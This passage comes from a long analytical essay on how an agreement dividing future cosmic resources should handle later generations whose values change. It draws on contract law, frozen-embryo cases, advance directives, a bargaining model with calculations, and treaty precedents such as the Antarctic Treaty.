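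Kimel suggests that people can protect themselves by making more cautious promises, such as a promise to try. Bagchi answers that the earlier self decides how cautious to be, and a person who has no doubts won't add conditions. The condition that would help most, "unless I change my mind", would leave hardly any promise. Bagchi still accepts that people need some continuity to make plans and take responsibility, and doesn't think that changing one's mind justifies imposing losses on others.

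The losses would be far greater in a division of the future. A woman who regrets promising to collect a friend from the airport loses an afternoon. B*'s members could lose any say over 70 percent of the universe, for as long as the agreement lasts, because of a decision by people who understood much less than they do. The founders might also have based that decision only on who was winning an arms race that year.

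Bagchi writes about people who made their own promises, but most of B*'s members may have been born long after the signing. They couldn't bargain over the terms, and they couldn't refuse the benefits in advance, which on Pettigrew's account weakens any obligation to reciprocate. Madison's idea of tacit consent does little to show that they are bound. If every galaxy already belongs to somebody under the agreement, living on B's share shows only that they needed somewhere to live. Some of those the agreement affects most, such as artificial minds not yet created, may have had no party to represent them at the signing.

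These are serious objections, but they don't show that B*'s members may take what belongs to A or C. C's successors never consented either, least of all to a world in which B*'s members could take their galaxies. Everyone born after the signing will live under some arrangement that earlier people made or failed to make. The value of revising one's ends also counts in C's favour. B*'s members can reconsider their values and act on the results with 30 points, and C's members need their 20 points to do the same.

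The objections are much stronger against terms that protect no other party. If the founders forbade their successors to reconsider B's doctrine, or made the agreement unchangeable even when every party wanted to change it, they would restrict later people without giving anyone else the security that could justify the restriction. The successors would have good reason to ignore such terms.

The hardest complaint to answer is that one party has far more members than the other. Suppose B* grows to trillions of members, while C has a few thousand and still holds 20 percent of everything. A bargain between long-dead founders doesn't seem enough to justify so unequal a division. B*'s members could reasonably ask C to renegotiate, and C's members might act badly if they refused to discuss it. But if numbers alone entitled B*'s members to take C's galaxies, C's founders would have gained nothing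 by signing, since a small party needs an agreement mainly to protect it from larger ones.

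## How the law treats commitments made by an earlier self

If B*'s members took their complaint to an ordinary court, they would almost certainly lose. Matsumura (2014) explains in *Binding Future Selves* that courts deciding contract cases look for a "meeting of the minds", or shared intent, at the time of the agreement, not at the time of performance. People often have to decide before they know everything that matters, and judges expect them to live with the result.

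A court can set a contract aside because of a shared mistake about a basic fact, because one side signed under threat (duress), or because the terms were grossly unfair (unconscionability). It can also excuse a party from a promise that an unexpected event has made impracticable to keep. If a concert hall burns down, for example, its owner doesn't have to provide it for next week's concert. But this excuse doesn't cover events that the parties could have foreseen, and in a division of the future, few events are easier to foresee than a change of values, because the parties sign expecting to reflect.

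The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in 1983 that a change of goals differs from a wrong guess about the world. Suppose a restaurant owner agrees to buy wine from a vineyard for five years. If wine becomes cheaper, he is disappointed, but he can still see why he signed. If he converts to a religion that forbids alcohol, the contract will look senseless or even wicked to him, though all his predictions may have come true. Kronman thought this kind of regret could destroy people's confidence in their ability to make lasting commitments. But he used the argument mainly against court orders that force people to perform personal services, which he saw as a form of self-enslavement. He was willing to let courts make them pay damages instead.

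Bagchi gives a political reason for leniency. Some people care most about keeping their commitments, while others care more about being free to revise them. She thinks a liberal state shouldn't take sides between them by enforcing promises for their own sake, so contract law needs another justification. Protecting people who have relied on an agreement is an obvious candidate.

### Three disputes over frozen embryos

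American courts have made an exception to the ordinary rule in some disputes between divorcing couples. In one case, a Massachusetts couple had married in 1977. After the wife had two ectopic pregnancies and lost both fallopian tubes, they turned to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and she gave birth to twins in 1992.

Before each egg retrieval, the couple had to sign a form stating what the clinic should do with any frozen embryos in various circumstances. On the first form, in 1988, the wife wrote that if they separated, the embryos should return to her for implantation, and her husband signed it. He signed six more forms while they were still blank, and she then filled in each one with much the same words. When the marriage ended, four embryos remained, and he asked a court to stop her from using them.

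In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found for the husband. It doubted that the form was a contract between the spouses, since its purpose was to instruct the clinic. The form had no time limit, and four years had passed. It also covered separation but not divorce, and the husband had signed it before it was filled in. These are fairly ordinary reasons for not enforcing a document, but the court added that it would not enforce even a clear agreement if it made someone a parent against his or her will. It noted that Massachusetts had abolished lawsuits for breaking a promise to marry, and that a mother there could not validly agree to give up her baby for adoption until the fourth day after the birth.

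In *Kass v. Kass* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals enforced a form that Maureen and Steven Kass had signed at a fertility clinic. It said that if they could not decide what to do with their frozen embryos, the clinic could use them for research. Less than four weeks after signing, they confirmed this in a draft divorce agreement. Three weeks after that, Maureen told the hospital that she objected, and she later argued that the five embryos were her only chance of genetic motherhood. The court held that the couple could change the form only together, because advance agreements would have little purpose if they were binding only while both people still agreed.

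The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the passage of time. The Massachusetts court doubted that a form signed four years earlier still reflected what the husband wanted. The New York court noted that freezing embryos gives people years to change their minds, and thought this made it particularly important to honour their choices from before the dispute. The results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because enforcing the form would have made a man a father in Massachusetts but prevented a birth in New York.

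Tamera and Trip Witten had 17 embryos in storage under an agreement that required both signatures before anyone could use or destroy them. She wanted to use them to try for a child, and he objected. In *In re Marriage of Witten* (2003), the Iowa Supreme Court held that either of them could withdraw from the agreement until the embryos were used or destroyed. If they couldn't reach a new agreement, the embryos would stay frozen, and whoever opposed destroying them would pay for storage. The court cited a study in which only 12 of 41 couples made the same choice about their embryos after treatment as before it.

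*Witten* is weaker support for letting people change their minds than it first appears. The trial judge had reached the same result by enforcing the couple's agreement, which already gave each spouse a veto. The higher court rejected that reasoning but upheld the order, so the principle it adopted did not change the outcome for the Wittens.

### What courts and legislatures have done since

Several courts have since followed New York's approach. In 2006 a Texas appeals court enforced a couple's agreement to destroy their embryos, although the ex-wife wanted to use them. The state's highest court declined to hear that case and a newer one in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Supreme Court rejects case that could have imperiled IVF access* (2024). In 2019 Connecticut's highest court enforced a similar agreement against a man who wanted to preserve the embryos. He said he had changed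 his mind, the ABA Journal reports. But the judges left open whether they would enforce a contract that made someone a genetic parent unwillingly, according to JURIST's *Connecticut Supreme Court upholds agreement in frozen embryo case* (2019).

In New York, Texas and Connecticut, enforcing the agreement also spared someone unwanted parenthood. These decisions show that a change of mind is often not enough to escape an agreement, but they leave open whether the same courts would enforce one if doing so made someone a parent against their will.

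Other courts weigh the two people's interests, and the one who doesn't want a child usually wins. In 2023 a divided Michigan appeals court awarded an embryo to an ex-husband, partly because it thought he shouldn't be forced to have another child with his ex-wife. The state's highest court let the decision stand, according to WDET's *Michigan Supreme Court rules in embryo custody case* (2025). The lawyer Susan Crockin describes a rare exception in which an Ohio court in 2024 put a cancer survivor's interest in having a child ahead of her ex-husband's later objection.

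Legislatures have not settled on one answer either. A 2018 Arizona statute requires courts to give the embryos to the spouse who intends to let them develop to birth, even if the couple had agreed otherwise. New York's legislature focused on the quality of the original decision. Since February 2021, an agreement giving one partner control of the embryos has been binding there if it is in writing and each partner had independent legal advice before signing.

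In *E.L. v. A.S.* (2025), a New York husband argued that this statute invalidated forms that he and his wife had signed in 2020 without lawyers. The trial judge disagreed because the couple could not have followed a rule that did not yet exist, and applying it to them would have cast doubt on every earlier embryo agreement in the state.

Iowa's highest court also does not excuse every change of mind about a child. In *P.M. v. T.B.* (2018), it enforced a contract against a surrogate mother who was not the child's genetic parent. The couple who hired her had relied on her commitment when they entrusted their embryos to her, and without it the child would never have existed.

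### Why the later choice should win

Matsumura thinks cases such as *A.Z.* and *Witten* depend on what he calls the "different selves rationale". On this reasoning, the person who made the commitment differs so much from the person who now objects that the first can't bind the second. This is partly Matsumura's interpretation, since the Massachusetts judges in *A.Z.* never claimed that the husband had become someone else, and Matsumura accepts that courts were also uneasy about the orders they would have to issue. But the Iowa court in *Witten* relied on the legal scholar Carl Coleman, who had suggested that a decision made before IVF could later seem like that of a "completely different person".

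Matsumura mainly objects that this reasoning gives no grounds for preferring the later self. The husband in *A.Z.* first agreed that his wife could use the embryos and later wanted to stop her. Both choices concerned whether he would have children. If the subject is so personal that a court must respect his decision, the court has as much reason to respect the first decision as the second.

Matsumura objects to favoring the later self on the ground that it knows more, because the same person will know still more after the trial and may change his mind again. Norma McCorvey was the "Roe" of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 case that established a constitutional right to abortion. She campaigned for abortion rights in the late 1980s, turned against them after a religious conversion in 1995, and asked a court to reopen her case in 2003. In *J.B. v. M.B.* (2001), New Jersey's highest court let a woman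 change her mind about her frozen embryos and upheld a ruling for their destruction. Neither she nor her ex-husband could reconsider once the clinic had destroyed them.

This reply works best against irreversible orders. Keeping the embryos frozen, as Iowa does, at least lets both people reconsider, but it isn't neutral in practice. Tamera Witten was 36 and had a history of fertility problems, so a long delay gave her ex-husband most of what he wanted.

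Matsumura also doubts that courts can confine the reasoning to intimate matters. Adults choose sterilisation or give up children for adoption, and can rarely undo either decision because they later regret it. People sign away constitutional rights in advance when they accept private arbitration or agree to keep an employer's secrets. It is also unclear whether people change their minds more about family than about other things. Matsumura cites an analysis of several studies in which people were more likely to regret decisions about education and careers than decisions about romance and family. If a change of heart about embryos releases someone from an agreement, B*'s members could ask why a change of heart about the purpose of the universe doesn't release them.

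The right to reconsider also disadvantages the person who holds it. Having a child, like dividing a galaxy, usually requires someone else's cooperation, and people give up less in return for a commitment that the other side can drop.

### One life story

Matsumura's own case for enforcement draws on the theory of narrative identity, which holds that people create their identities by fitting their experiences into a life story. The philosopher Marya Schechtman is one of its leading defenders. A born-again Christian who becomes an agnostic can include both stages in her story, and each helps to explain the other. In one study, a participant who had become a Christian claimed not to be the same person as five years earlier, but Matsumura points out that this participant was still describing a single life and explaining how it had changed.

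He concludes that healthy adults seldom experience their past choices as a stranger's. They can also plan for the people they will become, and he thinks courts treat them with more dignity by holding them to those plans than by assuming they could not have meant them.

Matsumura admits several limits. The usual defences still apply if the bargaining was unfair or the form didn't anticipate what happened. Courts may lack the power to make some orders, such as requiring a surrogate to have an abortion or forbidding her to have one. Expectations about men and women can shape the stories people tell about themselves, and may lead some people into commitments that aren't truly their own. Severe dementia and some dissociative disorders can leave a person unable to form a coherent story at all. The philosopher Galen Strawson denies that everyone experiences life as a story, although Matsumura doesn't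 take him to mean that exceptions are common.

If B, a party to the division, had split into B1 and B2, both could give an accurate history that began with B's founders, so a judge could not use those histories to choose between them.

### Margo's earlier wishes

The problem takes a harsher form with advance directives, in which people set out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses a medical student's account of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed mystery novels, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and she kept painting much the same picture. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier, while her mind was sound, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening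 illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin argues that respecting Margo's autonomy means following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of eating a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has pleasures, but he thinks she can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so her last competent opinion still stands. He allows that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but says doctors who did so would violate her autonomy.

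The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't plan their lives around the kind of overall theme Dworkin has in mind. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and expect misery that never comes. Margo can't correct that mistake, and Dresser thinks doctors should give great weight to the interests of the woman in front of them.

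The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged a different part of the argument in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), arguing that a person can value something without being able to survey her whole life. People who value something, rather than just want it, think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Many patients in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this way. One patient she discusses cared about contributing to a research project and looked down on activities that only filled his time. If Margo still has values of this kind, her present wishes carry an authority that enjoyment alone would not give them.

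Dementia is a poor model of reflection because it takes away the abilities that reflection uses. Margo can't recall her reasons for signing the document or explain what was wrong with them. After honest reflection, B*'s members could state the founders' arguments fairly and say why they had rejected them. Dworkin favours the earlier wishes because he thinks Margo can no longer form a competent judgement to replace them. His argument therefore gives founders no similar authority over successors who can still form one. Margo's document, like the young Russian's, was not part of a bargain, and she could have torn it up at any time before she became ill.

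The dispute is still useful when a party's members have lost abilities through illness or manipulation. Under Jaworska's test, a judge would ask whether they still value anything, not only whether they are content or remember the founders. Dresser's reply suggests a separate protection for those who fail that test. Even if they have no authority to change the founders' plans for the share, they can still suffer, so trustees who carried out those plans would have to consider how the plans affected their lives.

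### Applying the cases to a division of the future

The embryo cases give B*'s members only limited help. The Massachusetts court refused to force a man to become a parent. The nearest equivalent in a division would be an order forcing B*'s members to do something they now abhor, such as stocking planets with predators because B's founders had promised A that they would. Kronman's argument seems to support letting them compensate A instead, perhaps with part of their share. But their main promise is to stay out of A's and C's galaxies, and enforcing that promise doesn't force them to take part in anything. If C gave up nearby resources in exchange, it also relied on that promise, much as the couple in *P.M. v. T.B.* relied on the surrogate's.

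In each of these cases, a state could enforce the ruling against both sides, and its legislature could change the rule for later couples. Independent powers that divide the future may, like the Anglican churches, have no such authority above them. When the judges in *A.Z.* set the form aside, the law still determined who controlled the embryos. If the powers' rights to distant galaxies came only from their agreement, setting it aside might leave no law to determine who controlled those galaxies.

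The cases also cover very short periods. The Kasses' clinic stored embryos for at most five years and the Wittens' for ten, and four years was long enough to trouble the Massachusetts judges. The ordinary rule, that the parties' intentions at signing decide what an agreement means, developed for people who would usually live with their own bargains for a few decades at most. Applied to an agreement lasting a million years, it would give the founders far more power over later people than the parties to an ordinary contract have. That is a reason to be cautious about extending the rule, though C's members would need protection just as much in the last year as in the first.

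Finally, the husband who signed the forms was the same man who later objected to them, at least for every ordinary legal purpose, whereas most of B*'s members never signed anything. A company is a closer legal model, because it must keep its contracts even after all its directors and shareholders have changed. If B's founders had formed a company to hold their share, a court could easily identify who had to keep their promise to C, and it would not need to decide whether anyone in the company still held B's view.

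## Writing terms that allow for changed values

A company's founders can write into its charter what later directors may change, who has to approve the change, and where the assets go if the company breaks up. The parties to a division of the future could do the same for their shares. But a clause that allows for one party's changed values often makes the agreement less secure for another, so the drafters need some idea of how much the parties gain from having an agreement.

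### What an early agreement is worth

In March 2026 Forethought gave a numerical example of the contest between two superpowers, in which the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each side's utility, which measures how good an outcome is for that side, is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so multiplying its resources by ten adds 1 to its utility. The winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0. At even odds, each side's expected utility is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as the utility of having 100 units for certain. An even split gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

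If one side's chance of winning is p, it will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units instead of the contest, and its rival will accept anything above 10^(4(1 − p)). The joint gain from an agreement is whatever remains after both sides have received these minimums:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The gain is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 879 when it has a 99 percent chance. Both sides prefer an even split to the contest until the stronger side's chance passes about 92 percent. At 99 percent, the stronger side would demand at least 91 percent of everything.

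Waiting lowers the expected joint gain from any starting odds, though a side that is behind might want to wait in case its luck changes. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance today, and in a year that chance will be either 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The joint gain is about 8,410 units now. In a year it would be about 9,350 or 6,020, for an average of about 7,680. The average is lower because the gain falls faster as the odds become more lopsided than it rises as they become more even. The proof assumes that today's odds are the best forecast of tomorrow's, since a side that expected its chances to improve would already have raised its estimate.

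Forethought concludes that both sides should prefer to sign early. The leader has some reason to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share of today's gain. In the model, however, each side is assumed to want the same things after signing.

### Adding a change of values to the model

The following extension is not in Forethought's essay. It assumes that the two powers, here called North and South, each independently have a 20 percent chance of adopting the other's values. Each outcome is scored by the number of units that serve North's original values, whichever power holds those units. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the calculation sets a minimum utility of zero.

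Without an agreement, nearly everything serves North's original values if North wins and keeps them (probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4) or if South wins and adopts them (probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), for a total probability of 0.5. Otherwise those values get at most 1 unit. Expected utility is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the contest is still worth about 100 units.

Under an even split with the holder rule, there are four possibilities.

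| What happens | Chance | Units serving North's original values | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side changes | 64% | 5,000 | 3.699 |
| Both change | 4% | 5,000 | 3.699 |
| Only South changes | 16% | 10,000 | 4 |
| Only North changes | 16% | 0 | 0 |

Expected utility is 0.68 × 3.699 + 0.16 × 4 = 3.155, which is the utility of about 1,430 units. Under the doctrine rule, 5,000 units serve North's original values whatever anyone comes to believe, so the split is worth 5,000. Both rules devote an average of 5,000 units to those values. The doctrine rule scores higher only because it removes the risk that North changes its mind and nothing serves its original values.

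Suppose instead that a side whose values change adopts a view that neither side originally held and that the other side would not adopt. South can no longer convert to North's values, so the contest is worth less, with an expected utility of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, or about 40 units. The holder rule gives 0.8 × 3.699 = 2.959, or about 910 units, and the doctrine rule still gives 5,000.

The results differ when they are scored by the values that North's people end up with. If a side can change only by adopting the other side's values, there is a 32 percent chance that exactly one side changes and everyone then wants the same thing. Under the holder rule, all 10,000 units then serve the shared values, and in the remaining cases North's people have their own 5,000. Expected utility is 0.32 × 4 + 0.68 × 3.699 = 3.795, equivalent to about 6,240 units. The doctrine rule gives 5,000 because each original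 view always gets half of the resources. The contest gives 0.32 × 4 + 0.68 × 2 = 2.64, equivalent to about 440 units.

If any change is to a third view, the holder rule is worth 5,000 units by the later values, because North's people always control their own half. The value of the doctrine rule falls to about 910, because nothing serves their new view in the 20 percent of cases where they change.

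| Values used for scoring | Possible change | No agreement | Holder rule | Doctrine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's original values | To the other side's values | 100 | 1,430 | 5,000 |
| North's original values | To a third view | 40 | 910 | 5,000 |
| North's later values | To the other side's values | 440 | 6,240 | 5,000 |
| North's later values | To a third view | 100 | 5,000 | 910 |

Someone has to choose which values to use for scoring before there is anything to calculate. The probability of change doesn't help with that choice, because it can be 20 percent whether the change would be a discovery or a corruption. Pettigrew's approach to changing selves might suggest averaging the scores under the original and changed values, but someone would still have to choose the weights. The doctrine rule comes out ahead if the original values get more than half the weight when the change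 is to a third view, or about 15 percent when it is to the other side's values. The founders and their successors would disagree about the weights for the same reasons they disagreed about the rule.

The case for signing is clearer. In every row of the table, an even split under either rule is worth at least nine times as much as no agreement. If two powers can't agree on a rule, each would therefore do better to accept the one it likes less than to fight. This depends on the powers being as risk-averse as the model assumes, and on the agreement lasting. A split that collapses after a century may be worth little more than the contest it replaced.

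### Fixed shares with free use

The simplest terms are the holder rule with no limits on use. They suit parties that expect to learn a great deal, because a party that changes its mind can redirect its share the next day.

The main danger is that parties may use the resources they freely control to threaten each other. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups may threaten to create the things their rivals most want to avoid. If they carry out some of these threats, the future could lose much of its value or become worse than nothing. A change of values can expose a party to new threats. Once B's successors came to believe that wild animal suffering was the worst thing in the universe, A would know to threaten them with more of it.

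A ban on certain uses would help. Forethought suggests forbidding parties to build weapons or do what others regard as serious harm. But the signatories would choose the bans using their present values, and might ban something that later turned out to be extremely good. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to psychedelic drugs and MDMA, which most rich countries have criminalised, although a hedonist might think them among the best goods money can buy. A ban on attacks, threats and the creation of victims seems safer than a ban on whatever most signatories find repellent.

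Some people would rather not divide the resources at all. In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), finm's forum summary of Forethought's essay, a reader called OscarD fears that two separate camps would waste resources on competition and war. OscarD would prefer the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together, with each having some influence within it, because one agent unsure about morality can make trades more easily than two rivals. That might prevent many threats, but it wouldn't remove the need for rules about changed values. If B had 30 percent of the influence and its members split into two factions, someone would still have to decide who spoke for B.

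### Expiry and renegotiation

States often limit how long their agreements last. In a random sample of international agreements, just over half of the environmental ones and more than 80 percent of the economic ones had a finite duration (Koremenos 2020, *The Continent of International Law*). *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states choose time limits more often when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk, and less often when limits are burdensome. A division of the future would be extreme in all three respects, so this pattern doesn't tell us whether its drafters should set a time limit.

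A time limit can make hesitant parties willing to sign an agreement. The first American draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1965, would have lasted indefinitely. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the treaty was originally limited to 25 years because America's European allies, fearing for their security and their economies, demanded it. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, after seeing how it worked.

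Another example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* credits the temporary start with helping to bring in countries other than the United States. The essay recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set number of years, such as 20, or after computers have done a set amount of work, unless people reauthorise them.

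A clock that counts computation would suit parties that use AI to reflect, since they might do centuries of thinking in a month. But if Torges is right that people need something like a lifetime to acquire new values, that clock could run out before anyone's values had changed. The drafters could require both a minimum number of years and a minimum amount of reflection.

An expiry date also helps when parties disagree about future growth. In the negotiations for the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, which also determined voting power. African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted quotas that could change. A short agreement with a date for renegotiation let both groups sign. C's adherents might accept 20 percent on similar terms if they expected to win many converts.

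Forethought suggests that a first deal might cover only the resources that people could use within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. But if one side had become much stronger by then, the new terms would reflect its strength, and much of the insurance would be lost. In the model, a side with a 99 percent chance of winning would never renew an even split. And if both sides knew when the deal would end, they might race for the strongest position, and the deal could collapse before that date.

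*The Antarctic Treaty*, which twelve governments signed in 1959 to keep Antarctica peaceful, contains a less dangerous kind of review. Once it had been in force for thirty years, any state with a vote at its regular meetings could call a review conference. A majority there can propose an amendment, but all the voting states have to ratify it. If they haven't done so within two years, any member may give notice and leave two years later. The treaty has no expiry date and the old terms remain in force during the talks, so no one can gain anything simply by refusing to agree before a deadline.

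The treaty also reduces the incentive to race for territory. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and the treaty neither recognises nor rejects their claims. While it is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica strengthens its case. A division could likewise state that a party cannot claim a larger share because it grew stronger or settled more territory before a review. Such a clause would protect weaker parties only if the stronger ones still obeyed it, and would do little for a party like C that wanted credit for its converts.

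Antarctica was an easier case than the galaxies would be, because a power that left a division of the galaxies could compete for nearly everything rather than for one frozen continent. A prudent agreement would let reviews change permitted uses, exchanges of territory or the reserve, but would require every party's consent to change the basic shares.

Expected changes in values can also affect the first round of talks. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) model a government that negotiates with another state while facing an election, knowing that any deal will be the starting point for later talks. The prospect of a successor with different preferences can help the negotiations or make them fail, and it affects how the states divide the gains. B's founders might similarly demand a larger share if they expected their successors to bargain badly for what the founders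 valued.

### Enforcement that can follow an amendment

Terms that allow for change are useless if nobody can alter the system that enforces them. Forethought considers several ways to hold two superpowers to a deal. They could grow at the same pace, each watching the other closely enough to respond to a small breach before it became decisive. Each could install AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the power that built them, or they could jointly create an impartial, AI-controlled military force.

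An AI enforcer would make it harder for B's successors to take C's galaxies, but it could also enforce a clause that every party had come to regret, such as one that kept three separate territories after A, B and C had converged on view D. The drafters could prevent this by requiring the enforcer to follow any amendment that all the parties accept. They would then have to specify how the enforcer can tell whether a party has really accepted an amendment, because otherwise someone could easily take C's share by forging the consent of C's leaders.

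### Limiting what people can sign away

Forethought also considers a cap on early deals. Society might forbid people to stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources, so someone who made a foolish bargain before reflecting would lose at most a tenth of her claim. Another kind of cap would limit the fraction that any one owner could hold.

Nardo's model of near and distant resources shows the effect of such a cap, though this calculation is not in Nardo's essay. The mundane side starts with half of each kind, worth 50.5 by its own values. Without a cap, trade raises this to 100, but its holdings are then worth only 1 if it later adopts the exotic side's values. If it can trade only a tenth of what it holds, it ends up with 60 percent of the near resources and 40 percent of the distant ones, which are worth 60.4 by its original values and 40.6 by the exotic ones.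 The cap therefore prevents most of the loss from a change of values, but also most of the gain from trade.

Capping the division itself would have a different effect. In the model of two superpowers, suppose they agree to share only 10 percent of the resources evenly and fight over the rest. The winner gets 9,500 units and the loser gets 500. At even odds, this is worth about 2,180 units to each, compared with 100 for an unlimited contest and 5,000 for a full split. For parties this averse to risk, a small guaranteed share provides a large part of the benefit of a full split. But the winner of the other 90 percent could probably take the loser's 500 units too.

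Tests of understanding would limit who may make a deal instead of how much they may stake. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s illustrates the case for them. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with extreme inflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became enormously rich. A person who sold her claim to a galaxy for a year's rent might be making the same mistake.

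Forethought would like a test to select for wisdom and reflectiveness as well as knowledge, but admits that people already disagree about how strict the standard should be for organ donation, euthanasia and some elective surgery. A test could also keep the poor and badly informed out of bargains that would have helped them. Someone could understand every term of a deal without knowing what she would value in a thousand years. A cap seems to protect better against changes of values, since it works even when nobody can foresee them.

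### Undoing a bad bargain

Forethought distinguishes between regretting a deal because it turned out badly, as the loser of a wager does, and discovering that one's reasoning was flawed at the time of signing, given what one could have known then. It suggests voiding deals in the second case on broader grounds than courts now accept. The parties could also agree that a future AI model will cancel their deal if it judges the deal to have been badly conceived. The people most likely to make disastrous deals might not think to include such a clause, so Forethought raises the possibility of making it compulsory.

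Suppose B traded away its distant galaxies, and its successors want them back. If a clerk confused two columns in the treaty, so that B gave up the galaxies it meant to keep, the mistake was evident at the signing. It was also evident if B's published creed already called for as many happy lives as possible and its negotiators overlooked that distant galaxies could support most of them. But if B's founders wanted only quiet lives near Earth, and their successors came to want more after a thousand years of thought, the founders made no mistake that anyone could have pointed out to them, so the trade should stand.

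The creed is the difficult case, because without a special clause B should bear the loss from misunderstanding its own values. A voiding clause shifts some of that risk to C, which can ask for better terms in return. The drafters can also make false claims of discovery harder by requiring proof from documents that existed at signing. Each party might deposit a statement of what it wants and why it thinks the deal provides it. Even then, a cunning party could deposit a statement that contradicted its own bargain and produce it later if the bargain went badly.

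Judges would find it hard to ignore what happened after the signing, and a trade that looks absurd in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time. The clause should also specify what replaces a voided term. If cancelling one bad exchange cancelled the whole division, the parties would be back in the contest they had signed the agreement to avoid, probably with very uneven odds. It would be safer to undo only that exchange and compensate anyone who had already relied on it.

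### A reserve for views that do not exist yet

An agreement can cause trouble by leaving people out. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg ended years of war between Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire, but it expressly excluded followers of every other confession. According to GHDI's *The Religious Peace of Augsburg*, the settlement broke down early in the next century and included Calvinists only when it was restored in 1648. A division among A, B and C could leave out people who come to hold views nobody has thought of yet, including members of A, B and C.

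The founders could set some resources aside. With a reserve of 10 percent, A's share would fall from 50 points to 45, B's from 30 to 27, and C's from 20 to 18. If each party's utility grows with the logarithm of its resources, each loses only a modest amount of utility.

A reserve could also narrow the gap between the two standpoints in the drift calculation. Suppose the doctrine rule applies and each side has a 20 percent chance of adopting a third view. With the reserve, North and South get 4,500 units each, and 1,000 go to whichever new view appears, or 500 to each if there are two. By North's original values, the split is worth 4,500 units instead of 5,000, a loss of a tenth. By its later values, expected utility is 0.8 × 3.653 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.04 × 2.699 = 3.511, equivalent to about 3,240 units, more than three times the 910 without the reserve. A party that valued every unit equally would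 find the reserve much less attractive.

A reserve gives people a reason to invent views. A's members could announce a new philosophy that recommended everything A wanted. *The Antarctic Treaty* offers a partial solution. Other states may join, but a newcomer can vote at the regular meetings only while it shows its interest through substantial scientific research, such as setting up a station. A division might similarly require a new party to show that its members had lived by their view for some time and that no existing share served it. This requirement would still favour views whose adherents could wait that long.

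The drafters also have to choose who looks after the reserve and what happens if nobody claims it. If it returns to the existing parties after a fixed period, they will have a reason to reject every newcomer until then. Leaving it untouched avoids this but wastes the reserve. The drafters could also set aside a larger reserve, made up of everything the parties haven't yet divided. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that new laws or treaties could make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. That would leave more room for later views, but it would also postpone the deal that was supposed to prevent a race.

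### Rules for drift, splits and mergers

After the Free Church's lawsuit, the Church of Scotland prepared a new constitution to make union with other churches easier, and Parliament recognised it in the *Church of Scotland Act 1921*. The church may restate its doctrine, provided that it keeps to the fundamental doctrines of the Christian faith. It may also change the constitution, but only in ways consistent with the first article, which sets out its belief in the Trinity and other central doctrines. Under the constitution, adherence to that article is essential to the church's continuity.

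The procedure for changing the constitution is slow. The General Assembly must send a proposal to the presbyteries, the church's regional councils, in at least two successive years. Two-thirds of all presbyteries must consent to the final version, and if they don't, the church must wait five years before trying again. The church may also unite with other churches "without loss of its identity", on terms it finds consistent with the constitution. In 1929 most of the United Free Church joined it.

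This is close to a descent rule with a protected core, and B's founders could copy much of it. Its weakness is that the church alone judges whether a change agrees with its fundamental doctrines, and even the first article binds the church only "as interpreted by the Church". That may be acceptable when outsiders have little to lose, but A and C would probably want someone else, such as an AI arbiter they had chosen together, to decide whether B had kept its core.

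A drift clause can also specify what the holder of an office must believe. GHDI reports that Catholics and Lutherans at Augsburg in 1555 couldn't agree on what should happen when a prelate left Catholicism, so King Ferdinand decreed that any prelate who did so must give up his lands and offices at once. The Protestant estates never formally recognised this rule, according to *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*. A rule about converts has a better chance of lasting if every party accepts it before anyone knows who will convert.

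If a party splits, the agreement needs a formula for dividing its share more than it needs a theory of identity. The agreement can fix B's total at 30 points and divide it among the branches in proportion to how many members each has on a stated date. It can also require a party to give back whatever it gains by deceiving a rival's members, without penalising open argument.

Other parties may want a say in mergers. In 1713 the treaties of Utrecht let Philip V, a grandson of the French king, keep the throne of Spain only if he gave up his place in the French line of succession. As Foreign Exchanges explains, this was to prevent the two kingdoms from merging. C might ask for a similar term to stop A and B from combining their 80 points under one government. The term could keep A's and B's institutions, armies and votes separate. But nobody can promise never to be persuaded, and if A's and B's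 members came to want the same things, they would probably cooperate anyway. C's protection should therefore not depend on A and B disagreeing.

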